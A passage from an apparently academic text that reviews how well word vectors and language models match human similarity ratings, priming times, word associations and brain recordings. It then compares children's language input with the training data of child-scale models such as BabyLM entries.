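The argument that human word meaning is distributional depends on a match between vectors and human behaviour, and researchers have tested this premise more often than the others. Landauer and Dumais compared their model with exam candidates, but a multiple-choice exam records only which answer each person picked. Later tests compare vectors with people's ratings of how similar two words are, how long they take to recognise a word, and their brain activity when they read one. Vectors nearly always do better than chance, but the size of the match varies enormously, and some of the highest scores turned out to depend on things other than meaning.

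### Similarity ratings

In the oldest kind of test, people rate pairs of words. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough asked people to score 65 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. *Gem* and *jewel* scored near 4, and *noon* and *string* near 0. About 25 years later, Miller and Charles collected new ratings for 30 of these pairs, and the averages correlated with the old ones at 0.97. Group averages are very stable, even though individuals may disagree about a pair.

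Researchers test a model by computing the cosine for every pair and correlating the cosines with the average ratings. Many use a rank correlation, which only measures whether the model puts the pairs in the same order as people do. Baroni and colleagues' prediction models all did well on the 1965 nouns, but that list runs from near-synonyms to pairs with nothing in common, so much of a model's score comes from telling these extremes apart.

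Later lists were harder. WordSim-353 has 353 word pairs with 13 to 16 ratings each, and its instructions did not say whether *similar* included words that were merely related, such as *car* and *petrol*. Two other raters then sorted the pairs into a similarity set and a relatedness set. The instructions for SimLex-999 told raters to ignore relatedness, so *car* and *bike* scored high and *car* and *petrol* scored low. About 50 people rated each of its 999 pairs.

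Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2017), in *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*, tried counting models and both versions of word2vec on these lists, with windows of one to ten words on either side and three corpora. The best model of each type had these rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Ratings | Counting | CBOW | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
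| WordSim-353, relatedness pairs | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| WordSim-353, similarity pairs | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.45 means the model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking (0.45 squared is 0.20). These results also come from the best of many settings. The average CBOW model reached 0.35 on SimLex-999, and the average counting model reached 0.10.

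The drop is expected, given how the vectors are built. *Car* and *petrol* appear together in many sentences, so a model places them fairly close together, and there is no way to instruct it to ignore this association. The best models for SimLex-999 used windows of only one or two words, and even they had this problem.

People, by contrast, can switch between the two kinds of judgement on request. Because the same knowledge yields different ratings under different instructions, a similarity rating does not directly measure a distance in memory. This is evidence against the idea that people compare words by computing a single cosine. People might still represent words as vectors and use some other operation on them to judge strict similarity.

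The lists also have faults. Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Understanding the role of linguistic distributional knowledge in cognition*, point out that the top pairs in MEN, a well-known list of relatedness ratings, include near-synonyms such as *cathedral* and *church*. Some researchers object to judging models by such ratings at all. Most psychologists would also want evidence from tasks in which participants are not asked about meaning.

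### Semantic priming

In a priming experiment, one word (the prime) appears briefly on a screen before another (the target). The participant either decides whether the target is a real word (lexical decision) or reads it aloud (naming). People respond to *tiger* faster after *lion* than after *room*. Neither task requires them to compare the two words, so psychologists take the speed-up as a sign of how closely the words are connected in memory.

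In 1995 Lund, Burgess and Atchley showed that HAL, their counting model, gave related pairs higher similarity scores on average than unrelated ones. Predicting how much a particular prime speeds up responses to a particular target is harder. Hutchison, Balota, Cortese and Watson tried this in 2008 with 300 pairs and found that scores from latent semantic analysis did not predict the size of the priming effect.

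Mandera and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The 2008 analysis also included measures of how often people produce one word in response to the other, which overlap with the scores and make a separate effect harder to find. The vectors may have been poor. The 2008 researchers also tried to predict the difference between each target's time after an unrelated prime and its time after a related one, and differences of this kind are unreliable. For example, if people take 600 milliseconds to accept *tiger* after *lion* and 630 after *room*, and each average has an independent typical error of 15 milliseconds, the difference is 30 milliseconds with a typical error of about 21 (the square root of 15² + 15²).

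In a German experiment in 2016, Günther, Dudschig and Kaup predicted reaction times directly rather than the differences between them. Similarity to the prime, measured by latent semantic analysis, was one of several predictors and had a small but significant effect, although the corpus had only about 5 million words.

By then a much larger dataset was available. The Semantic Priming Project had collected lexical decision and naming times for 1,661 targets, each after two related and two unrelated primes. Mandera and colleagues first predicted the times from the frequency, length and spelling neighbourhood of both words (the neighbourhood is the number of words with almost the same spelling). Then they added the distance between the prime's vector and the target's, and measured how much more of the variation they could explain:

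| Predictors | Lexical decision | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, length and spelling only | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| With latent semantic analysis | 43.9% | 32.7% |
| With the best CBOW model | 45.5% | 33.2% |
| With the best counting model | 45.7% | 33.2% |

Latent semantic analysis now added five points in lexical decision, with vectors from a corpus of only about 11 million words. The 2008 failure was therefore probably due in good part to how that study analysed its data. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the newer data include unrelated pairs, so a model gains credit simply for placing *lion* nearer than *room* to *tiger*, which the 1995 study had already established. The 2008 study tested the much finer distinction of which related pairs prime more strongly than others.

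One of Mandera and colleagues' further analyses comes closer to answering that question. It used only the 2,904 pairs in which people had produced the second word as an associate of the first, so all the pairs were related. In lexical decision, human association strengths explained 41.7% of the variation, and the best vectors of each of the three types explained between 41.0% and 42.3%. In naming, the human data did slightly better (32.7% against about 32%). Mandera and colleagues conclude that the vectors clearly outperform human association data. This seems too strong for naming, but it is remarkable that vectors built from text predict recognition speed about as well as other people's associations do.

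### Different tasks, different best models

Most studies of this sort test a few models on a few tasks, but Wingfield and Connell tested 540 models on 13 datasets. Besides counting models and word2vec, they included n-gram models, which look up how often two words occur near each other instead of comparing the words' contexts. They trained every model on three corpora: the British National Corpus (100 million words, carefully sampled from speech and writing), 200 million words of BBC subtitles, and 2 billion words that a program had collected from British websites, including typing errors.

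Their tasks went from what they regard as conceptually simple to conceptually complex. Choosing a synonym involves a single kind of relation between words, while priming involves many kinds at once. The best results were:

| Task | Best type of model | Best corpus | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing synonyms (TOEFL) | word2vec | Web | 95% correct |
| Rating similarity | word2vec | Web or subtitles | correlation 0.72 |
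| Rating relatedness | word2vec | Subtitles | correlation 0.80 |
| Listing things that go with an object | word2vec or n-gram | Subtitles | correlation 0.26 |
| Priming, lexical decision | Counting | Subtitles | 5.2% extra variation |
| Priming, naming | Counting | Subtitles | 2.4% extra variation |
| Judging words concrete or abstract | Counting | British National Corpus | 20.1% extra variation in the answers, 4.6% in their speed |

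The similarity figure comes from the easiest list. On 2,034 pairs of rare words, such as *apocalyptical* and *prophetic*, no model scored above 0.42.

For the fourth task, 200 people had written down things that go with each of 100 objects, such as *mouse* or *claws* for *cat*. Wingfield and Connell describe the correlation of 0.26 as a good result and back it with a Bayes factor above 10¹⁵, meaning the data are that many times more likely if the model's scores matter than if they do not. A Bayes factor measures confidence that a connection exists, not how strong it is, and with over a thousand pairs even a weak connection produces an enormous one. The model's scores explain only about 7% of the variation (0.26 squared).

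The result for the last task is more striking. In an earlier experiment, 312 people had classified some 10,000 words as concrete or abstract. Wingfield and Connell measured how far each word's vector lay from the vectors of *concrete* and *abstract*, and these distances predicted a further fifth of the variation in people's answers, beyond what frequency and spelling predicted. They relate the result to Connell's linguistic shortcut hypothesis. People could work out whether a cat is concrete by imagining one, but it may be quicker to notice which label *cat* goes with in their experience of language. A less interesting possibility is that *abstract* is an academic word, so its neighbours in the vector space are words from academic texts. Participants who had read such texts might still use this pattern.

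Wingfield and Connell conclude that no single model suits all of cognition, and that people use distributional knowledge flexibly, depending on the task. As tasks became more conceptually complex, the best-performing model changed from word2vec trained on a very large, messy corpus to a simple count model trained on a small, carefully compiled one. In the concreteness task, the trend held for both answers and response times, so it does not merely reflect a difference between considered judgements and fast reactions.

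The evidence for flexibility is good, but complexity is a doubtful explanation for it. Wingfield and Connell define complexity by the relations among the words in a task. Lexical decision and naming used the same primes and targets, yet each was best modelled with a different way of weighting the counts. The best model for naming explained only an extra 2.1% of the variation in lexical decision, compared with 5.2% for the best lexical decision model. What people have to do with the words must therefore matter too. The counting models also kept every dimension, whereas word2vec always compresses, so the contrast between the two types may partly reflect compression.

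This flexibility is also risky, because a researcher who can pick a new model for every task will find a decent fit almost anywhere. Wingfield and Connell limited the risk by preferring settings that worked across many models over isolated high scores. A harder test would be to choose the model on some tasks and then use it to predict results on a new one without further adjustment.

### Asymmetry and word associations

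Cosines cannot fit some human data, whatever the corpus, because they are symmetric, whereas human comparisons often depend on order. The cosine of *leash* and *dog* is the same in either order. But the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Word associations are even more asymmetric, since *leash* immediately brings *dog* to mind but *dog* seldom brings *leash* to mind.

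In 2007, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum used this as an objection to latent semantic analysis and similar models. They also objected that word associations can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. *Asteroid* is associated with *belt*, and *belt* with *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are almost unrelated.

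The usual measure of distance between vectors (1 minus the cosine) breaks the triangle inequality too. If two vectors are each 30 degrees from a third, both of those distances are 0.13, but the two vectors can be 60 degrees apart, a distance of 0.5. The angles themselves obey the inequality, so two words within 30 degrees of *belt* cannot be more than 60 degrees from each other, and their cosine is at least 0.5. If a static vector for *belt* were that close to both *asteroid* and *buckle*, those two words would have to be fairly similar.

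These objections apply more to the comparison than to the underlying data. Co-occurrence counts can give a different value in each direction when they are divided by each word's total. In the toy corpus from the section on word vectors, *drive* accounts for 2 of the 8 co-occurrences of *dog* (25%), while *dog* accounts for 2 of the 16 co-occurrences of *drive* (12.5%). PMI loses this difference because it gives the pair the same value in both directions. Griffiths and colleagues themselves proposed a model that learns from text but predicts associations with conditional probabilities, which can differ by direction.

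Rotaru, Vigliocco and Frank (2018), in *Modeling the Structure and Dynamics of Semantic Processing*, derived asymmetrical relations between words from cosines, which are symmetrical. They treated words as a network in which activation spreads. At each step a word keeps a third of its activation and passes on the rest to its neighbours in proportion to their cosines. If the cosine of *leash* and *dog* is 0.6, and the only other neighbour of *leash* is *collar*, also at 0.6, *dog* receives half of what *leash* passes on. If the cosines of *dog* with all its neighbours add up to 3, *leash* receives only a fifth of what *dog* passes on. After the first few steps, the pattern of activation accounted for the speed of lexical and concreteness decisions, and for various ratings, better than the cosines alone. Rotaru and colleagues still think that similarity judgements are largely symmetrical, and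 note that psychologists continue to debate whether associations are.

Mandera and colleagues compared models built from text directly with human word associations. For each cue word, they listed its 30 nearest neighbours in a model and measured how far the model's probabilities diverged from the human ones. A perfect match would score 0, and vectors of random numbers scored 0.84. The best CBOW model scored 0.63 and the best counting model 0.70. The CBOW model therefore covers only a quarter of the distance between random numbers and a perfect match, although some of the remaining gap must be chance variation in people's answers.

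De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2017), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments with Distributional Models*, built a model from word associations. The contexts of a word in this model are the words that people give in response to it, rather than its neighbours in a corpus. They call it an internal language model because its data come from people's heads, and they call models built from text external. Internal models predicted human judgements of relatedness consistently better than the best text-based models. De Deyne and colleagues infer that word meaning has properties that text does not encode.

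That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who says *yellow* in response to *banana* draws on everything they know about bananas, whether they learned it from language or from experience. The comparison shows that people's knowledge differs from what these programs extract from these corpora. It cannot show how much of the difference comes from outside language, because a program might also extract the wrong things from text. One kind of human response to words can also be expected to predict another. In the priming data, which measured reaction times rather than judgements, text did as well as associations. However, Mandera and colleagues used only the strength of the direct link between two words, while De Deyne and colleagues used a word's whole pattern of associations, which carries more information.

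### Predicting brain activity

A brain recording gives thousands of numbers for a single word, so it allows a more detailed comparison than ratings or reaction times, which each give one number per pair of words. In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan nine people while they thought about 60 concrete nouns. They described each noun by how often it co-occurs with 25 verbs, such as *eat*, *push* and *hear*, in a corpus of a trillion words. From 58 of the nouns, they learned how each verb contributes to the activity at each point in the brain, and they used this to predict images for the other two. The predictions matched the two images to the correct nouns 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

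This demonstration was impressive but only partly distributional. The counts came from text, but the researchers picked the 25 verbs by hand because the verbs describe perception and action, so an embodied theorist could cite the result as support as easily as Landauer could.

Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2020), in *Traces of Meaning Itself*, used vectors that nobody had selected in this way. They analysed electroencephalograms (EEG), which measure voltage on the scalp many times a second. In one dataset 75 people read 960 English nouns, and in another 35 people read 150 German nouns, one word at a time. They fitted a regression from 300-dimensional word vectors to the voltages for 90% of the words, then used it to predict the voltages for the rest. The predictions worked best between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appeared, when the brain's response is known to depend on meaning. They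 were also more accurate than predictions from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have recorded by hand how words are related, for example that a robin is a bird.

Large language models made it possible to do the same with running text. The researcher gives a model the passage that participants read or heard, takes its internal vectors for each stretch of text, fits a regression from these to the brain responses, and tests it on responses left out of the fitting. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models and three sets of recordings, in the most cited study of its kind. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, gave the best predictions. In one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation, which is the most that can be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain responses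 better, and even untrained models with random parameters did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer architecture may be brain-like.

Other researchers compare models with brain recordings without a regression, using representational similarity analysis. They compute how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of sentences, do the same for the brain responses, and correlate the two sets of similarities. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 23 language models and fMRI data. Larger models with more training data resembled the brain more, as did models further trained to follow human preferences. Nonsensical prompts reduced the resemblance.

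### Simpler explanations of the match

The 2021 results have not held up well. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. In the first, ten people in a scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences word by word. In the third, five people in a scanner listened to eight stories. The critique had circulated since 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

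It mainly criticises how Schrimpf and colleagues divided the data. They shuffled the sentences before setting some aside for the test, so the regression could train on the second and fourth sentences of a passage and be tested on the third. Brain responses that are close together in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with language (a participant may be getting tired, for example). A regression can therefore do well just by predicting that the response to the third sentence will resemble the responses to its neighbours. Other studies usually hold out whole passages.

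To measure how much shuffling the data distorts the results, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted brain responses at least as well as GPT2-XL in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, its score necessarily fell to zero, while the score of GPT2-XL dropped but stayed above zero.

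That still left GPT2-XL with some real predictions to explain. Hadidi and colleagues then tried two simple properties of the text: the position of a word or sentence within its passage, and the number of words in each stretch of recording. For the passages they added GloVe, a set of static word vectors similar to word2vec's. To see how much of GPT2-XL's success these account for, they calculated

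Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT2-XL)

where R² is the share of variation that a set of predictors explains. With invented figures, suppose that GPT2-XL explains 10% of the variation, the simple properties explain 8%, and both together 11%. GPT2-XL then adds 3 points to the simple properties, which is 30% of its own 10 points, so the simple properties account for the other 70%. The real figures were higher:

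| Recordings | Shuffled data: share that nearness in time accounts for | Whole passages held out: share that simple properties account for |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | over 80% | over 85% |
| Sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With whole passages held out, adding GPT2-XL to the simple properties improved predictions at only about 3% of the measured points in the brain for the passages, 5% of the electrodes for the sentences, and nowhere for the stories. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL could predict, so its predictions are no longer a reason to call its architecture brain-like. Among models that compute contextual vectors, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with better brain prediction. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same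 group, had already attributed most of the match between models and brain recordings to properties such as sentence length and position.

The reanalysis also weakens the evidence from static vectors. In the passage data, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe could predict, and adding GloVe to them improved predictions at only 7.6% of the measured points. Sassenhagen and Fiebach's older, simpler experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it used single words, which have no position in a passage. It is now the better evidence on whether the brain's response to a word reflects the word's distribution.

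Some of the 2021 findings still held. Contextual models predicted brain activity better than static vectors in all three datasets, and GPT2-XL predicted the passage data better than the simple properties did with two of the three methods of extracting its vectors. Removing whatever position can predict may also remove some real language processing, because in the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning of the sentence. Hadidi and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effects of position from those of language processing.

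They also warn against applying their conclusion to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they checked that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain recordings better, though the results are mixed. An independent assessment in *Open reviews* (2025) likewise concludes that the mistake is limited to a particular line of papers.

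Recent studies have found both matches and mismatches between language models and the brain. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after compression of the vectors and under newer measures of similarity, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. If models trained on other data had also matched the brain, position and similar properties would have been the obvious explanation, so this is some evidence that language contributes to the match. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to suggest what the sentences with poorly predicted brain responses had in common. Two themes stood out, social and emotional understanding and physical common sense, and further training of GPT-2 XL on these themes brought it closer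 to the brain data. All of the texts were stories, which often focus on people and their feelings, so the study could have missed other gaps.

GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Hadidi and colleagues also tested some newer models, including small Llama models, and the simple properties accounted for most of those models' predictions too. These results do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would do, but the weakness was in the recordings and the analysis, which a bigger model would not fix.

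### What a correlation shows about mechanism

Even a perfect correlation between word vectors and human data would not show whether the strong distributional hypothesis is true. As with Miller and Charles's ratings, the vector of *tiger* would match reaction times and brain recordings just as well if people had learned about tigers from zoos and picture books.

A match with human data also does not show which algorithm people use. In the priming data, the best counting model and the best CBOW model were within 0.2 points of each other, although they compute their vectors in quite different ways. Mandera and colleagues find word2vec more psychologically plausible because it resembles conditioning, but that argument comes from research on learning, and the reaction times do not show whether it is right.

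Research on vision has tested how reliably a good fit identifies the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted twenty image-recognition models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers then had each model in turn produce artificial judgements, fitted all twenty models to these, and found that the true source did not always fit best. They had adjusted every model with a regression before comparing it, much as the brain studies do, and a flexible enough adjustment lets a wrong model imitate the right one. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that vision models that predict one brain region equally well can differ sharply in how they relate to other regions. They argue that good predictions make a model a useful tool, but that a claim about shared computation needs stronger evidence.

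The same dispute has arisen over reasoning. De Varda and colleagues reported that the number of tokens a language model generates while working through a problem predicts how long people take over it, and concluded that the two are strongly aligned. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that this treats a correlation as causal. A harder problem can make people take longer and a model generate more tokens even if they solve it in quite different ways.

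Researchers have begun to design tests that a model matching the brain only superficially would fail. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compares model vectors with baselines made of nuisance properties, and combines prediction scores with three other kinds of evidence, one of which involves removing the supposed mechanism. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built language models to explain the brain and proposes to use them as biologists use fruit flies, altering them to see what changes. One such alteration, brain-tuning, adjusts a model's internal vectors until they fit recordings from people more closely. Such an experiment can establish which properties of a model cause it to match the brain, but not whether the brain relies on the same properties, because the experimenter has altered only the model.

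## How much language a learner receives, and of what kind

The programs in these comparisons learned from very different amounts of text. Landauer and Dumais's encyclopedia contained fewer words than an ordinary adult hears and reads in three months, while the training text of a current language model contains as many as a person would encounter in thousands of lifetimes. If people build part of their word meanings from language, they must do so from the amount and kind of language they receive.

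### Counting the words

According to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, young children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. That is 1.2 to 12 million a year. Frank gives 30 to 40 million as a rough upper limit for the total by age three.

Wingfield and Connell estimate how many words a person encounters from the age of five by adding up plausible daily habits. Over a year, ordinary conversation supplies 11.7 million words, two hours of television a day 2.7 million and one hour of reading a day 6.6 million, or about 21 million in total. At that rate, a person has encountered 315 million words by 20 and 1.15 billion by 60. Someone who reads for three hours a day and never watches television reaches 1.73 billion by 60.

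Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, put the training data of current language models at 1 to 10 trillion words. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because most developers of leading models keep their training data private.

| | Words | Lifetimes (to age 60) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child, one year | 1.2–12 million | 0.001–0.01 | Frank |
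| Child by age 3, upper limit | 30–40 million | 0.03 | Frank |
| Adult, one year | 21 million | 0.02 | Wingfield and Connell |
| Person by age 20 | 315 million | 0.3 | Wingfield and Connell |
| Person by age 60 | 1.15 billion | 1 | Wingfield and Connell |
| Latent semantic analysis, encyclopedia | 4.6 million | 0.004 | Landauer and Dumais |
| Latent semantic analysis, larger TASA corpus | 11 million | 0.01 | Wingfield and Connell |
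| word2vec, Google News | up to 100 billion | 87 | Wingfield and Connell |
| Current large language models | 1–10 trillion | 870–8,700 | Feng and Frank |

The largest training sets therefore hold about 8,700 lifetimes of language, or about 5,800 lifetimes of the keen reader.

### What the gap in scale shows

Wingfield and Connell argue that a model is not a plausible account of how people use distributional knowledge if it can imitate them only after processing far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. For example, if a word occurs once in every 100 million words, the average 20-year-old will have encountered it about three times, but it will occur 100,000 times in a corpus of 10 trillion words. A person cannot learn the meaning of such a word from repetition alone, as a program can.

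This objection counts against particular models more than against the strong distributional hypothesis. Latent semantic analysis predicted priming with vectors from only 11 million words, and several of the best models in Wingfield and Connell's own comparison used corpora of 100 or 200 million. Much of the text used to train large language models covers things that hardly any 20-year-old knows, such as tax law in several languages, and nobody has measured how little text would be enough to cover the knowledge that people share.

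People may also need less text than the model because they see the things others are talking about, are born with useful expectations, or learn more from each sentence. In all three cases, they could still be learning from the contexts of words. The gap in the amount of text shows that people differ from the model, but not how. Training a model on as much text as a person receives would not prove that the two learn alike.

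Connell and Lynott set three conditions for psychologists who want to draw conclusions about the mind from a language model. First, the model should train on no more text than a person could encounter, which they estimate at about 200 million words for a 20-year-old who rarely reads and 2 billion for an avid reader over 60. Second, it should learn by a transparent mechanism that people could plausibly have. Third, researchers should not assume that it represents all of word meaning, because people also learn from perceiving things and acting on them.

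Their second condition favours counting models, which strengthen the link between two words each time they occur together. Word2vec is more controversial. It learns by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and uses the error to adjust the weights. Critics object that new learning of this kind can wipe out old knowledge in a way that human learning does not. Transformers do worst, since they also rely on backpropagation, have up to trillions of parameters and are hard to interpret. But transparency mainly affects how useful a model is to a psychologist. The brain is not transparent either, so opacity alone is no evidence that a model works differently from a person.

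The conditions on amount and on scope interact. Connell and Lynott cite work by Shahmohammadi and colleagues in which visual information improved prediction models trained on a very small corpus, but made little difference to models trained on far more language than a person experiences. Connell and Lynott speculate that perception makes up for limited language in a child's early years, and that language matters more as experience of it accumulates. This would explain why a text-only model needs so much text, though the evidence comes only from tests of similarity and relatedness.

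### What a child-sized amount is enough for

Children and language models differ in how much language they receive, in what order, and from what sources. An experiment can isolate one of these differences only if it holds the other two constant, and many of the best-known studies do not.

The earliest studies tested whether a small corpus contains enough information. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe how Martin Redington, Nick Chater and Steven Finch looked for word classes, such as nouns and verbs, in 2.1 million words of speech to children. By Frank's figures, a child hears that much in 2 to 21 months. Redington and his colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words as targets and the 150 most frequent as contexts. For each target, they counted how often each context word occurred two words before it, one before, one after and two after. This gave every target a vector of 600 numbers.

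Keeping the positions separate matters for grammar. In "the dog is", *the* comes immediately before *dog*. It also comes immediately before *spoon* and *garden*, but hardly ever before *went*. When Redington and colleagues grouped words with similar vectors, the groups closely resembled word classes. The method also classified new words as nouns or verbs better than chance. In related work, the same approach succeeded on French, German and Mandarin.

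The method classified content words, such as nouns and verbs, better than grammatical words like *the*. It grouped words by meaning less consistently. One cluster of nouns consisted of foods (plus *playdough*), but the words in many other clusters had little in common in meaning. Redington and colleagues held the amount, order and source of the language fixed, so their result shows that a child's input contains this information, but not that children use it. The transcripts were already divided into words, whereas infants have to divide speech into words themselves.

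In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The limit reflects a claim in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. The rules limit only the amount of text, so teams may change the text itself, its order and the model's design.

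The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model in the studies it compares chose correctly in 81% of pairs after 10 million words and in 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. Most of the learning therefore took place within the first 10 million words.

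Results are much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, where chance is 50%. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

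These models also get more from their corpus than a child could, because they can train on the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears most sentences once. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words. The organisers at first allowed any number of passes, reasoning that people can return to what they remember. Since 2025 they have limited models to ten.

The third challenge, in 2025, attracted 32 models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that the most effective entries changed the model's design or training objective. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry matched the overall score of the best version of the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The small models also could not learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, as large models can.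 Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

For 2026 the organisers added a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) invites work on other languages too. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, as of 6 May, the best scores on the English, Dutch and Chinese versions of the grammar test were 80.75%, 81.70% and 78.60%. The English score is lower than the older record of 86%, probably at least partly because that record predates the limit on repeated passes.

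### *The* and *a*

BabyLM scores have no direct counterpart in two-year-olds, because choosing between two sentences is a strange task for a young child. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) instead tested 45 models using recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said *the* or *a* before a singular noun, they gave each model the preceding conversation and the rest of the child's sentence, and recorded the probability it assigned to *the* and to *a*.

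Their first test asks whether the speaker can combine both words freely with nouns. Only about a quarter of the nouns that the children used appeared with both *the* and *a*, and some psychologists have taken low figures like this as a sign that children repeat memorized phrases. But a speaker who combines them freely would also produce a low figure. Most nouns occur only once or twice in a recording, and most have a favourite partner (people say *the bathroom* but *a bath*). The favourite accounts for about 82% of uses on average, so a noun that occurs k times will appear with both words with a probability of roughly

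1 − 0.82ᵏ − 0.18ᵏ

The chance that a noun appears with both words is 0 if it is used once, 30% if it is used twice and 63% if it is used five times. Vázquez Martínez and Yang averaged this chance over all the nouns, using an estimate of how often each occurs, and expected 24.2% of the children's nouns to appear with both words. The actual figure was 25.1%.

The second test concerns the function of *the* and *a*. When speakers mention something that someone else has just mentioned, they must either keep the other person's article or switch to the other one. After "Is it the dog or the little boy?", one child kept the article and said "The dog", where "A dog" would have been odd. After "Have you ever had an itch?", another child switched and pointed out "the itch over there". Adults talking to each other switch 21.5% of the time, and the children switched 22.6% of the time.

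Thirty of the 45 models passed the first test, although four of them did so only because they chose *a* nearly everywhere. Only two passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on about 30 billion. Two- to three-year-olds have heard about 10 to 20 million words. Vázquez Martínez and Yang conclude that no model trained on a comparable amount matches the children on both form and function. Two typical models trained on 10 million words switched about 43% of the time, as if the conversation had no effect on their choices.

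The study compares existing models that differ in design and source of text as well as amount, so it cannot attribute the failures to amount alone. One family of models within it, all versions of RoBERTa, comes closer to a controlled comparison (though the models with the least text are also smaller). Averaged over three models at each size, their results were:

| Words in the corpus | How often the model switched between *the* and *a* |
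|---|---|
| 1 million | 47% |
| 10 million | 35% |
| 100 million | 28% |
| 1 billion | 28% |
| Adults, for comparison | 21.5% |

More text helped up to 100 million words, but not beyond that. One of the two successful models was trained on 100 million words from the British National Corpus, so something other than the amount of text must distinguish it from the RoBERTa models trained on the same amount. The large gap between the typical small models and the children is solid evidence, but the exact number of successes is not, because a model that switched 23.9% of the time passed and one that switched 24.7% of the time failed. A few models trained on 10 million words switched only 26% or 27% of the time, but their training text included the recordings used in the test. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested no model with a billion parameters or more, which leaves out all the strong models of 2026.

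### Order, and learning that speeds up

Children start with short, simple sentences and get to complicated ones later. Entrants in the BabyLM competition most often try to copy this by sorting their training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but Bazin and colleagues report that this approach has brought no consistent improvement. Orderings based on how the model responds to the text do help, but no parent could arrange a child's language that way. The order of a child's input may also matter less than it seems, because parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to what the child already knows.

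Something does change as children grow, though. Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 months to 3 years, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are

odds = H × (t / a₀)^κ × exp(ξ − δ)

where t is the child's age, a₀ a reference age, H a constant for waking hours, ξ the child's efficiency as a learner and δ the difficulty of the word. The exponent κ is the interesting part. If children merely accumulated evidence at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and a child who went from 20 to 22 months would have 1.1 times the odds of saying the word. Frank's estimates of κ for five sets of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Even the lowest of these multiplies the odds by 2.7 over the same two months.

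Frank then trained a series of GPT-2 models on amounts of child-directed speech from 0.5 million to 24 million words. The models' exponents clustered around 1, so their gains stayed proportional to their input, whereas the children learned more from each additional word as they gained experience. He suggests that older children process speech faster and use the words and grammar they already know to interpret new sentences.

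Frank's figures for children depend on what parents hear them say, so some of the acceleration may come from better pronunciation rather than better learning. His second explanation is also compatible with distributional learning. In Landauer and Dumais's growth formula, a learner gains more from meeting a word after reading more other text, though this effect is much weaker than Frank's. His study varies the amount of input the models receive, but he takes the evidence on order from earlier work.

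### Where the language comes from

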